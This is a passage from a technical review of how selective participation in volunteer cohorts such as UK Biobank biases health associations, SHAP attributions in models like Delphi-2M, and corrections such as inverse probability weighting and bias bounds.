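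The most direct evidence on doctor-recorded diagnoses comes from ALSPAC, the study of mothers and children in Avon. *Factors associated with participation over time in the Avon Longitudinal Study* uses general practice records. Children diagnosed with depression before 18 had 0.79 times the odds of taking part (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.97), while children diagnosed with asthma before age 8 had 8.71 times the odds. The asthma estimate is so large that it is hard to believe. It comes from an analysis that imputed missing data, and asthma was the only diagnosis for which an analysis of complete records gave a different pattern. Still, a diagnosis doesn't necessarily deter people from taking part, and some may join because a study is about their condition.

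Selection was stronger for the brain, heart and body scans that UK Biobank began in 2014. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) compared 47,920 scanned participants with about 450,000 unscanned ones. At their first visit, years before any scan, the scanned group had about half the odds of reporting that a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes. Some of the unscanned participants had died by the time scanning began, or had a pacemaker or another implant that ruled it out.

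Both groups had taken cognitive tests at the first visit, so Lyall and colleagues could also check whether this selection changed associations. Only about a third of participants took the reasoning test at that visit. Diabetes was associated with a reasoning score 0.054 standard units lower among people without a scan, but only 0.019 lower among people with one. For reaction time, the association was half as large in the scanned group. Standardised coefficients can shrink when a condition is rarer, but halving the odds of a fairly rare disease would shrink them by only about 30%. A study of diabetes and cognition that used only scanned participants would therefore probably understate the association, even compared with the rest of UK Biobank.

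Evidence that selection created a new association is weaker. Munafò and colleagues examined about 1,000 pairs of mothers and children in an ALSPAC sub-study that required DNA samples from several visits. A genetic score for smoking was associated with the mother having a degree in the sub-study (odds ratio 1.20, p = 0.03) but not in the full cohort (odds ratio 1.01). This is consistent with collider bias, because smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study and mothers with degrees were more likely to be. But the score raised the odds of smoking by only 7% per standard deviation and was not itself associated with being in the sub-study, so chance is a plausible explanation.

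A result found in two cohorts could still be due to selection. Tyrrell and colleagues found genetic correlations of 0.32 to 0.63 between continuing to take part in ALSPAC and agreeing to the food, activity and mental health requests in UK Biobank. A genetic correlation measures how much the same genetic variants affect two traits, and 1 would mean complete agreement. Similar people drop out of both studies, so the same distortion could appear in both.

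### Associations compared with the census

To measure the distortion in the original recruitment, Van Alten and colleagues calculated 21 associations between pairs of characteristics such as age, education, employment and health, first among 491,268 UK Biobank participants and then among 687,491 people in the census sample. All 21 associations differed between the two groups, with p-values below 0.00000001. Even trivial differences would be statistically significant in samples this large, but several of these were big.

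The association between sex and age also changed sign, like the one between age and poor health described earlier. In the census sample, women were about 1 percentage point more likely than men to have been born before 1950, but in UK Biobank they were 2.5 points less likely.

Paid work and poor health show how such a change comes about. People in poor health were 50 points less likely than others to have paid work in the census sample, but only 30 points less likely in UK Biobank. As odds ratios, these are about 10 and 3.5. Combining them with the published averages and the overall participation rate of 5.45% gives approximate enrolment rates for four groups:

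| | Not in poor health | In poor health | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has paid work | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.94 |
| No paid work | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.32 |

Poor health hardly affected enrolment among people with jobs, but cut it by two thirds among people without them. The second group includes healthy retired people, who joined readily, and people too ill to work, who mostly didn't. The participation ratio therefore varies with employment, which is the condition for a biased odds ratio. The health questions in the two sources were similar but not identical, so the rates are rough. However, *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakening of the link between employment and health using the Health Survey for England instead of the census. The correlation between employment status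 and overall health was −0.25 in the survey and −0.06 in UK Biobank.

These 21 associations may be unusually vulnerable, because almost all the characteristics affect whether people volunteer. Van Alten and colleagues also weighted participants to resemble the people invited and examined death from any cause, an outcome outside the census. Most associations with lifestyle changed little, with the exception of physical inactivity. Compared with people who did more than 7.5 hours of activity a week, inactive people had 1.34 times the death rate before weighting and 2.03 times after.

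### Weighted genetic studies

Two teams have used weights to study how selective participation affects genome-wide association studies, which test at least hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for association with a trait. Genes are a useful test case because people don't choose which variants they carry.

Schoeler and colleagues weighted UK Biobank participants to match 21,816 people in the Health Survey for England on 14 variables, then compared weighted and unweighted results for 19 traits. Of the 1,690 associations that were significant in either analysis, 25% shrank by at least a fifth after weighting, 17% grew by at least a fifth, and none clearly changed direction.

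Some of these changes are noise. Weighting reduced the effective sample to roughly 36% of its original size, which makes each estimate less precise. This loss of precision alone would change the estimated effect of a variant that had only just reached significance by a fifth or more about 40% of the time. Among 153 genetic correlations between traits, the average change was 0.07 and the largest was 0.31, but only five changes were statistically significant. Among 234 Mendelian randomisation estimates, only two changed significantly: the effect of education on BMI and the effect of smoking on eating fruit. Estimates changed most for social and behavioural traits and less for cholesterol and blood pressure.

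The second team used weights based on the census. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, studied ten traits in 376,900 participants. To avoid picking variants that had looked strong in UK Biobank by luck, they took ones that other studies had already linked to each trait:

| Trait | Average change in the variants' effects after weighting |
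|---|---|
| Drinks per week | +18% |
| Years of education | +11% |
| BMI | +9% |
| Severe obesity | +8% |
| Height | +2% |
| Breast cancer | −16% |

Height, which has little influence on who volunteers, barely changed. The team also estimated heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that the measured variants account for. Weighting raised the estimate from 14.8% to 17.8% for education and from 0.5% to 4.3% for type 1 diabetes. The diabetes estimate calls for caution because the disease is rare, so a few patients with large weights can dominate the result. Another reason for caution is that the three new genetic associations that weighting produced for diabetes do not appear in earlier studies.

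The two teams disagree about the direction of the bias. For BMI, Schoeler and colleagues found that weighting lowered heritability from 24% to 19%, while in the 2025 study it stayed about the same (22.8% and 23.8%). Van Alten and colleagues argue that their weights are better because the census sample is much larger, had a response rate of 95% instead of 68%, and let them include region and restrict the comparison to people near an assessment centre. These are good reasons to prefer the census weights, but the disagreement means that we can't treat a weighted estimate as the true value when judging an unweighted one. Both studies found that the heritability of education was too low without weighting, and that bias varies greatly between traits.

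### Different selection in men and women

Differences in how often men and women carry genetic variants can be a sign of selective participation, and detecting them requires no outside survey. Outside the sex chromosomes, each variant should be equally common in men and women in the general population. In 2021 Pirastu and colleagues reported that many variants were more common in one sex than the other in UK Biobank and among customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Van Alten and colleagues noted in 2025 that this pattern is absent from datasets that enrol people more passively.

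The likely explanation is that some traits affect participation differently in men and women. Suppose half of all people carry a variant that encourages schooling, and that 5.5% of men with the variant enrol, compared with 5% of men without it and 6% of women with or without it. Then 52.4% of male participants and 50% of female participants carry the variant. *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* (Lee and Han, 2022) shows mathematically that a variant with the same effect on participation in both sexes could not produce differences as large as those in UK Biobank. Because so few people take part, Lee and Han expect little bias unless characteristics interact in their effect on enrolment.

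This is good evidence that such interactions occur in a real cohort. The earlier ALSPAC example, in which mothers' education affected sons' and daughters' response differently, also supports this. Weighting removes only part of the pattern. In the 2025 study, it reduced the apparent heritability of sex from 1.13% to 0.95%, when it should be zero.

### Evidence that the distortion is small

Many epidemiologists think that selective participation rarely matters for associations. Fry and colleagues argue that studies of how exposures relate to disease can give widely applicable results without representative participants. Cornish, Tilling and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using Linkage to Electronic Primary Care Records* that selective participation often biases estimates of how common something is but appears less important for associations, with exceptions.

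The main empirical support comes from Batty, Gale and colleagues, who compared in the *BMJ* in 2020 how risk factors predicted death in UK Biobank and in the health surveys of England and Scotland, which have much higher response rates. According to van Alten and colleagues, Batty's team concluded that volunteer bias was of little importance. Tyrrell and colleagues read the same comparison as showing wide variation, with some associations too strong in UK Biobank and others too weak. The association between smoking and lung cancer, for example, was weaker in UK Biobank. Both readings could be fair, since a hazard ratio can be noticeably too low and still show that smoking is dangerous.

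Stamatakis and colleagues (2021) weighted UK Biobank to match the Health Survey for England and also found only small changes in how lifestyle predicted death. Together with the mostly small changes under the census weights, this is reasonable evidence that the main risk factors for death look similar in UK Biobank and the population. But about a third of people don't respond to the surveys, and if the same kinds of people avoid both a survey and a cohort, the two could agree and both be wrong.

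Simulations can also suggest that collider bias is small. Stocks, Häggström and Fritz (2025), in *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, studied why men with a higher BMI are slightly less likely to be diagnosed with localised prostate cancer but more likely to die of it once diagnosed. The higher mortality may be an artefact of looking only at patients. If heavier men need some other strong risk factor, such as a genetic one, to end up with a diagnosis, then heavier patients would have that factor more often, and it might cause the extra deaths.

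Each of the 500,000 simulated men had a BMI and an unmeasured risk factor. Both affected the chance of diagnosis and, among the roughly 4% who were diagnosed, the chance of death. In most scenarios that the paper describes as plausible for prostate cancer, the bias in the odds ratio for BMI was under 4%, even when the unmeasured factor had a very strong effect. The largest bias in these scenarios was 7.8%, which is far too small to explain BMI's association with death.

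The bias was small largely because BMI has so little effect on diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 0.92 per standard deviation. Other settings gave different results:

| Change to the simulation | Bias in the odds ratio for BMI |
|---|---|
| None | +0.8% |
| BMI has a much stronger effect on diagnosis (odds ratio 0.33) | +14.7% |
| BMI and the unmeasured factor strongly reinforce each other's effect on diagnosis | +25.6% |
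| They strongly weaken each other's effect | −20.8% |
| They strongly weaken each other's effect, and the unmeasured factor has no main effect | −41.6% |

In the last row, a true odds ratio of 1.12 becomes 0.65, so a harmful exposure looks protective. Stocks and colleagues found no reports of an interaction between BMI and genetic risk of prostate cancer, so they had good reason to treat these as extreme cases. But their study examines selection by diagnosis rather than by volunteering, so the 4% figure can't serve as a general estimate for UK Biobank, where poor health and employment do interact in their effect on enrolment.

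### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies examined different variables. Paid work and poor health were already present when people decided whether to join, and both could influence that decision. Death came years later, so it could be linked to enrolment only through its causes. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collider stratification bias II* that collider bias tends to be largest when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect selection, and smaller when one or both are linked to it only through a common cause. If both links are indirect, the bias is typically under 5%, but it can reach 10% to 25% when there are interactions or the variables are very common.

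They also give a formula for the largest possible bias when an exposure and an unmeasured cause of the outcome both affect selection. Let the unmeasured cause multiply the risk of the outcome by $D_1$ among exposed people and $D_0$ among unexposed people, and let it multiply the chance of selection by $R_1$ and $R_0$. The risk ratio is then wrong by a factor of at most

$$\frac{D_1R_1}{D_1+R_1-1}\times\frac{D_0R_0}{D_0+R_0-1}.$$

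The limit is 1.06 if all four numbers are 1.2, 1.78 if they are all 2, and 5.2 if they are all 4. These are worst cases, and the actual bias is usually much smaller. A weak unmeasured cause therefore can't bias the result much, but a serious illness that keeps people at home and often kills them might.

The size of the true effect matters too. A bias of 5% hardly changes the interpretation of an odds ratio of 2, but can turn 1.04 into 0.99. Small biases therefore matter in studies of air pollution, which has modest effects on an individual's risk. Chen, Chen and Kaufman (2024), in *Differential Participation, a Potential Cause of Spurious Associations in Observational Cohorts*, found a counterintuitive association between fine particles and mortality among people who had answered a Canadian health survey in 2000 and 2001. They attribute it to sick people declining to take part. If pollution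 had already made some people too ill to answer, those who lived with polluted air and still answered would tend to be healthy in other ways. Leaving out the first years of follow-up, when this difference should be greatest, gave more plausible results.

Whether an analyst can trust UK Biobank therefore depends on the association being studied. The association between genes and height is fairly safe to estimate from it, and the one between smoking and death probably is too, but the one between current health and employment is not.

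### Similar associations can hide different interactions

None of these comparisons tests a pattern like the one in the opening case, where the association between age and disease differs between people who live alone and people who don't. Van Alten and colleagues compared pairs of variables, and the mortality studies compared risk factors one at a time. An association can be correct on average even if selection distorts it in opposite directions in two groups.

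In the constructed population from the previous section, being older triples the odds of disease whether or not people live alone. Suppose half the population is older and 18.5% of people live alone at each age, as in UK Biobank. Suppose also that a diagnosis halves enrolment among older people who live alone but raises it by 18% among older people who live with others, perhaps because a partner encourages them to enrol. Diagnosis does not affect enrolment among younger people.

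| | Population | Cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for age, everyone | 2.96 | 2.95 |
| Odds ratio for age, living with others | 3.00 | 3.54 |
| Odds ratio for age, living alone | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Interaction odds ratio | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The overall odds ratio would match that from a representative survey almost perfectly. A flexible model fitted to the cohort would still give age much less weight for people who live alone, and SHAP interaction values would show this difference.

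A survey large enough to check a main association may be much too small to check an interaction. If 18.5% of respondents live alone, the estimated difference between the two groups' log odds ratios has a standard error about 2.6 times that of the overall log odds ratio, so the survey would need to be nearly seven times as large to estimate the difference as precisely.

### Recruitment effects in Delphi-2M

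These problems also affect Delphi-2M, a model that Shmatko, Jung and colleagues introduced in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They adapted the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories, and trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Instead of words, Delphi-2M takes a person's diagnoses in order, with the age at each one, plus sex, BMI, smoking and alcohol use. It predicts the rate at which the person will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases, or die.

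Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP values to measure how each entry in a participant's history changed the predictions. In one participant, a series of digestive diseases raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Across 100,639 participants held out of training, the attributions formed clusters of diseases that raise each other's predicted rates. They caution against interpreting these as causal relationships that could be used to change someone's future health.

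UK Biobank recruited only living people, mostly between 40 and 70, so its data include diagnoses going back to childhood but no deaths from before participants joined. The model's estimates of mortality are therefore too low at the ages when people were joining. Diseases that kill quickly, such as some cancers, are also too rare in the histories, because many people who had them died before they could enrol.

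A participant's BMI, smoking and drinking enter the history at recruitment. No participant dies before recruitment and some die after it, so a model could learn that the presence of these entries raises the risk of death, whatever they contain. Shmatko and colleagues warn that this jump in mortality can lead to false attributions. They also note that participants are healthier, more affluent and more often white than the general population, but they don't measure how much these differences change any particular attribution.

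### Record-source effects in Delphi-2M

A different problem is missing diagnoses. UK Biobank assembled its diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practices, hospitals, and cancer and death registers, but not every source was available for every person and period. If someone's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses that only hospitals make.

Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of people, only hospitals diagnose them, and hospital records are available for half the participants. Among people with a record of the first disease, 10% have a record of the second. Among everyone else, only 4.7% do, because many of them have no hospital records. The first disease therefore appears to double the risk of the second, and a model trained on these records can learn that association.

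Delphi-2M predicted rates of diseases found only in hospital records that were on average ten times higher for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. The SHAP values also showed stronger influences between diseases from the same source. Some of this pattern is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete records.

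These artefacts are separate from the effects of recruitment and would remain even if everyone invited had joined UK Biobank, so weights that correct for volunteering can't be expected to fix missing hospital data.

### What the Danish validation settles

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, without retraining it, to 1.93 million people in Danish national registers. This is a demanding test because the registers cover the whole population, not just volunteers. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for later diagnoses in UK Biobank. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country tended to be easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

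The result makes it very unlikely that Delphi-2M had mainly learned peculiarities of British volunteers, because its ability to rank people by risk carries over to another country and health system. But AUC depends only on ranking, so it would be the same if every predicted risk were half what it should be. It also changes little when a model is wrong about a small group. If a diagnosis in the constructed population halved enrolment among older people who live alone and had no effect on anyone else's, a model of that cohort would have a false interaction odds ratio of 0.5. Tested on the whole population, it would have an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.656 for a model without the error. This loss is about as large as the gap between the British and Danish results, but that gap could equally have other causes, such as the lack of lifestyle data in the registers.

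The Danish comparison also does not test the attributions for BMI, smoking and alcohol, because the Danish data lacked all three and Shmatko and colleagues had to treat them as absent. It does not settle the record-source effects either, because the Danish diagnoses came mainly from a national hospital register rather than from UK Biobank's mixture of sources. A direct check would be to refit the model to the Danish data and compare the SHAP values for the same pairs of diseases. Matching values could still reflect confounding that the two countries share.

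## Testing and correcting for selective participation

To correct an association for selective participation, researchers need the enrolment rates of people with and without the diagnosis at each combination of features. For age and living alone, that means eight rates. According to *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), these are the key figures for judging bias at recruitment, but published papers rarely report them.

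Sometimes existing records cover everyone invited. The chapter describes a US study of breast cancer among former Pan Am flight attendants, which used the airline's personnel records. Of 9,461 women, 64.4% took part, with relatives answering for those who had died. The rate was 46% for women who had died after a breast cancer diagnosis. Participants had worked for Pan Am for a median of 5.8 years, compared with 5.0 for everyone on the list. So participation varied with both disease and length of service. Bias in the odds ratio depends on whether long-serving women with breast cancer were especially likely to be missing, which these figures don't show.

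Most volunteer cohorts have limited data on the people who declined, so researchers estimate enrolment rates using a census or survey. They divide the number of participants with each combination of characteristics by the number of people in the population with that combination. This works only if the census or survey records the diagnosis as well as the features.

This correction can require data that would make it unnecessary. Gkatzionis and colleagues point out that with complete data on mothers and children, researchers would not need to restrict the analysis to those who stayed in the study. Likewise, a researcher who knew the diagnosis, age and household of everyone invited could calculate the association directly. The correction is worthwhile when the cohort also has measurements that the outside source lacks, such as blood tests.

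### When the population pattern is recoverable

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows when the population risk $P(Y=1\mid x)$ can be recovered from selected data. Without outside data or further assumptions, it can be recovered only if enrolment doesn't depend on the outcome among people with the same features, so that $r(x)=1$. The proof for the simplest case constructs two populations that have different risks but produce identical selected data.

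In the cohort from the constructed population of older and younger people, for example, older people who live alone have odds of disease of 0.15. Those odds could come from population odds of 0.6 and a participation ratio of 0.25, or from population odds of 0.15 and a participation ratio of 1.

Outside data help if some set of variables $C$ accounts for the link between enrolment and the outcome. The cohort must record $C$, and the researcher must know how common each value of $C$ is in the population among people with features $x$. Then

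$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_c P(Y=1\mid x,c,S=1)\;P(c\mid x).$$

In the earlier family history example, non-smokers with a family history enrolled more readily, which raised the risk among non-smoking participants from 6.4% to 8%. If the cohort data included family history, they would show a risk of 4% for non-smokers without a family history and 16% for those with one. If a survey found that 20% of all non-smokers have a family history, the risk among all non-smokers could be calculated as 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 16% = 6.4%.

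If enrolment depends only on the disease, the disease's overall frequency in the population is enough to correct the cohort's estimates. In the earlier example, where the disease halved enrolment at every age, a disease register would show that the overall odds of disease in the population are twice those in the cohort. Doubling the cohort's odds at each age then gives the correct 0.1 and 0.3.

Neither solution works when a diagnosis mainly deters older people who live alone from enrolling. The diagnosis itself affects enrolment, so no other variable accounts for the link between the two. The overall frequency of the disease doesn't show which groups the missing patients belong to. The researcher needs outside figures for each combination of diagnosis, age and living arrangement.

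Recovery also fails if some group never enrols. If no older people who lived alone and had a diagnosis had joined, the cohort's odds for that group would be zero whether the population odds were 0.6 or 6. UK Biobank, for example, excluded everyone who refused to give blood, so any correction has to assume that these people resemble participants with the same recorded characteristics.

### Inverse probability weighting

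In inverse probability weighting, a participant who had a 2.5% chance of enrolling stands for themselves and for 39 similar people who stayed away. For a model and its SHAP values, the procedure is:

1. Choose the target population and find data on the variables that affect enrolment, including the diagnosis if it matters.
2. Estimate each participant's probability of enrolling. With a few categories, this only requires dividing one count by another. With many variables, researchers usually fit a second model that predicts participation.
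3. Give each participant a weight $w_i$ equal to one divided by that probability.
4. Fit the disease model by minimising the weighted total of the prediction penalties, $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, where $\ell$ is the penalty for one person.
5. Use the same weights for the SHAP background. If the software accepts only a plain list of people, draw them from the cohort with probabilities proportional to their weights.

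Suppose each of the four groups in the constructed population has 8,000 people. Everyone enrols at 10% except older people who live alone and have a diagnosis, who enrol at 2.5%. For older people living alone, weighting works like this:

| | With a diagnosis | Without one | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| Participants | 75 | 500 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 40 | 10 | |
| Participants after weighting | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 |

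Everyone in the other three groups has a weight of 10, so their odds don't change. The weighted odds are again three times as high for older people, whether or not they live alone, and the false interaction disappears.

The weights matter more for the model than for the background. These are the marginal SHAP values, in log-odds, for an older person living alone:

| What the researcher weights | Ordinary value for being older | Interaction with living alone, total |
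|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | −0.37 |
| Background only | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| Model only | 0.59 | 0 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0 |

The value of 0.59 is too high because older people are under-represented in the unweighted background, which makes being older look more unusual than it is.

Weighting restores the number of people in a group, but the participants may differ from the people they represent. The 75 participants with a diagnosis may be the fittest of the 3,000. If so, counting each of them 40 times will give the right odds for age and living alone, but a model that also includes walking speed or blood results could be wrong.

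### Interactions in the weighting model

Researchers often estimate the enrolment probabilities with a logistic regression that has no interaction terms. Gkatzionis and colleagues show that weights from such a model allow for at most a small selection bias in the odds ratio. If enrolment follows a log-additive model, using weights from a log-additive model without interactions is equivalent to assuming that selection has not biased the odds ratio. They recommend including interaction terms, whichever type of model researchers use.

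In the constructed example, a log-additive weighting model with separate terms for age, living alone and diagnosis would multiply all four odds by the same number, so the interaction odds ratio would stay at 0.25 instead of the correct value of 1. Adding every two-way interaction wouldn't correct it either, because the artefact comes from the three-way interaction between age, living alone and diagnosis.

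This seriously limits ready-made weights. The UK census asks about general health but not about most specific diseases, so weights based on it can't include a three-way term for one particular diagnosis. They might reduce bias in many associations, as they appear to in UK Biobank, without correcting a false interaction.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make estimates less precise, as they did in UK Biobank. A common approximation for the effective number of participants is

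$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the 2,975 participants give about as much information as 2,500 equally weighted ones, a modest loss. Real weights can vary much more. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, simulated selective enrolment from *All of Us*, the US volunteer cohort, and tried four standard weighting methods. The actual number of participants was 3.8 to 11.8 times the effective number. At 11.8, a cohort of 12,000 gives about as much information as 1,000 equally weighted people.

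Suppose that 0.1% of the 3,000 older people with a diagnosis who live alone had enrolled. Three participants would then represent all of them, each with a weight of 1,000. One more such participant would raise the weighted odds from 0.6 to 0.8, and one fewer would lower them to 0.4. Analysts often cap the largest weights to avoid such swings, but this brings back some of the bias. In the original example, capping the weights at 20 would give odds of 0.3, half the correct value.

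### A sensitivity analysis for an attributed interaction

Without outside data, a researcher can still ask what enrolment pattern would be needed to explain a finding. Suppose a cohort model has an interaction odds ratio of 0.5 between age and living alone. The population value is 0.5 divided by the artefact,

$$B=\frac{r(1,1)\,r(0,0)}{r(1,0)\,r(0,1)},$$

so selection explains the whole interaction if $B=0.5$. The odds ratio should come from the model's predictions and not from a SHAP interaction value, because the SHAP value also depends on the background.

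It's hard to judge whether $B=0.5$ is plausible until we translate it into enrolment rates. In each row below, 10% of people without a diagnosis enrol:

| Effect of the diagnosis on enrolment | Neither feature | Older only | Living alone only | Both | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deters only people with both features | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Each feature lowers enrolment by about 4 points | 10% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.49 |
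| Encourages people with one feature, deters people with both | 10% | 12% | 12% | 7.2% | 0.50 |

The first row seems plausible for a disabling illness. Rough UK Biobank figures in the previous section gave a participation ratio of 0.32 for poor health among people without paid work, so a ratio of 0.5 in one group would not be extreme. The row seems less plausible for a condition such as type 2 diabetes. UK Biobank participants with diabetes had between 0.69 and 0.94 times the odds of agreeing to four later requests. If the participation ratio were 1 for people with neither feature and between 0.7 and 1 for everyone else, $B$ would be at least 0.7. The population interaction would then be at most 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and selection could explain only part of the finding.

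The same calculation works for the confidence interval. If the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.71, an artefact of 0.71 is enough to make it include 1. In the first row's pattern, this would happen if 7.1% of people with both features and a diagnosis enrolled, compared with 10% of everyone else.

The researcher can see how an assumed participation pattern would change the attributions by subtracting $\ln r(x)$ from the model's log-odds and recalculating the SHAP values, without refitting the model. Repeating this for several plausible patterns would show which attributions stay similar under all of them.

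Some simulation studies of selection bias vary only how strongly the exposure and the outcome each affect participation. Gkatzionis and colleagues advise also varying the interaction between the two, because it determines the bias. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, which introduces a graphical method, uses a logistic model of participation without this interaction. When only about 5% of people enrol, such a model allows for hardly any bias in an odds ratio, so the results could understate the bias.

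### What the published bounds cover

A bound gives the largest bias that could arise under stated assumptions. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2019) derives the previous section's formula for the worst-case error in a risk ratio. The formula covers the causal effect of one exposure, and a researcher has to supply four numbers describing how strongly an unmeasured factor relates to the outcome and to selection.

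They apply it to a Brazilian study of Zika virus and microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The odds ratio was 73.1, with a lower confidence limit of 13.0, but the study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Suppose access to medical care changes the risk of microcephaly by a factor of two and is related to abortion by factors of 1.7 among infected women and 1.5 among others. The largest possible bias is then a factor of 1.51, so the odds ratio corrected for this bias would be at least 48.4.

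Smith and VanderWeele also calculate how large the four numbers must be, if all are equal, to explain away an observed risk ratio $R$:

$$\sqrt{R}+\sqrt{R-\sqrt{R}}.$$

For the Zika study, this value is 16.6, or 6.7 for the lower confidence limit. An unmeasured factor that strong is hard to imagine. But for a risk ratio of 1.3, which is more typical of cohort studies, the value is only 1.54.

The formula assumes that, among people with the same exposure and the same value of the unmeasured factor, selection is unrelated to the outcome. This is more plausible for a disease that develops years after enrolment than for a diagnosis that itself keeps people from taking part. The formula also assumes that researchers have dealt with confounding and measurement error. *SelectionBias* (2023) describes an R package that tests whether this bound is sharp, meaning that the bias could be that large.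 The package also calculates newer bounds that use the same four numbers and are always sharp.

None of this directly bounds an interaction, but a researcher could apply the formula separately to people living alone and people living with others. If each group's risk ratio for age could be wrong by a factor of 1.27 in either direction, the ratio between the two could be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. An observed ratio of 0.5 would still be below 1 after correcting for the largest such error, but one of 0.7 would not.

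The bound from Liu and colleagues concerns how badly a model might predict in the target population. If $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\phi\,\ell\mid S=1\bigr].$$

Here $w$ weights participants by the causes of selection that the researcher can observe in the population, such as income. The factor $\phi$ accounts for the other causes by assuming the worst case for each participant. The method requires individual-level population data on at least one cause of selection, but only means and variances for the other variables. This is more realistic than requiring complete data.

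In simulations with *All of Us*, the bound gave a valid upper limit in 97% of tasks, compared with 82% for the best alternative, ordinary weighting on the observed causes. Liu and colleagues also trained models on emergency patients from a Boston hospital and tested them on *All of Us*. The bound was close to the true loss for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. *All of Us* consists of volunteers, although Liu and colleagues treat it as nationally representative, so the test shows that the bound works between two selected samples, not for the US population.

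The bound assumes that the outcome is unrelated to selection once all the causes of selection are known, and the procedure for finding missing causes can't select the outcome as one of them. The bound therefore doesn't cover cases where the diagnosis being predicted deters people from enrolling. A reassuring bound also doesn't show that an attributed interaction is real, because a small overall loss can hide large errors in a small group, as can the overall AUC in the Danish test of Delphi-2M.

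### Accuracy and stability within the cohort

Testing a model on held-back participants can't detect selective participation, because those people also chose to take part. In the constructed example, the unweighted model predicts a 13.0% risk for older people living alone, and 13.0% of the held-back participants in that group have the disease. The correctly weighted model predicts 37.5%. A researcher who chose the model that was more accurate on held-back participants would reject the one that is right for the population. Weighting the test results would fix this only if the weights were good.

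A stable attribution can still result from selective participation. Refitting a model on random subsets of the cohort, or with another algorithm, tests whether an attribution depends on chance or on the choice of method. But every refit uses people selected in the same way, so a false interaction caused by selection will recur, and will look more stable in larger cohorts.

Bareinboim and colleagues say that researchers can rarely detect selection bias from the data alone. A useful check therefore has to use some outside knowledge.

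### Negative controls and other cohorts

A negative control is a pair of variables known to be unrelated in the population, so an association between them in the cohort is a warning sign of selective participation. In the earlier ALSPAC example, a mother's education shouldn't affect her child's sex, but the two were associated among families who returned a later questionnaire.

A negative control that reveals no bias is weaker evidence than one that does. Testing the mother's BMI instead of her education would have revealed no problem in the same families. The ideal control for testing an interaction between age and living alone would be a condition that discourages enrolment just as the disease does, but whose odds ratio for age is known to be the same whether or not people live alone. Few conditions are likely to meet both requirements.

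Refitting the model in another cohort is a useful test for selection if that cohort is missing different kinds of people. A study that visits people at home, for example, wouldn't lose those who can't travel to a clinic. Health registers that include everyone are better still, since nobody has to volunteer. The comparison should use the same features, scale and SHAP background. If the interaction disappears, selection could be the reason, but so could differences in the populations or in how doctors record diagnoses.

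Agreement between two samples is weak evidence that a finding is free of participation bias if the same kinds of people stayed away from both. In ALSPAC, the false association between education and having a son also appeared among families who came to a clinic visit when the children were about 17 (p = 0.006).

Another option is to exclude people who have the disease at enrolment or are diagnosed soon afterwards, and study who develops it later. IARC cites an argument that this prevents bias from non-response, provided nothing else that influences participation also affects the disease. For cancer, the chapter suggests allowing about five years for disease that was present but undiagnosed at enrolment. Excluding these cases would remove the direct effect of a diagnosis on enrolment, but it wouldn't help in the family history example, where nobody was ill at enrolment but a cause of the disease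 affected who joined.

### Machine-learning corrections

Machine-learning researchers have developed many corrections for unrepresentative training data. In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) compared several of them and proposed instead making predictions only for people who resemble the study participants. Their T-Net method trains one neural network to predict whether a person would have been in the study and another to predict the disease. If the first network classifies someone as a likely non-participant, the system refers them to a doctor instead of giving a prediction. A variant called MT-Net uses one network for both tasks.

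In simulated data, two existing corrections did worse than no correction. The three corrections that Chauhan and colleagues examined most closely had nearly perfect accuracy for selected patients but were close to guessing for the rest.

This gap comes from how they generated the data. Among selected patients, two rules predicted the outcome almost perfectly, but one was always wrong for everyone else. Nobody could tell from the selected patients' outcomes which rule to trust.

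The gap was smaller in real health data with simulated selection. With the same three corrections, accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower for non-selected patients in a COVID-19 dataset, and 15 to 33 points lower in a diabetes survey.

T-Net and MT-Net came closest overall to the accuracy of an ideal model, but the comparison favours them. Chauhan and colleagues scored the existing corrections on all patients, but scored their own methods only on the patients for whom those methods produced a prediction. Withholding some predictions may still be sensible in a clinic, although the patients left without one could be those whom medicine already serves badly.

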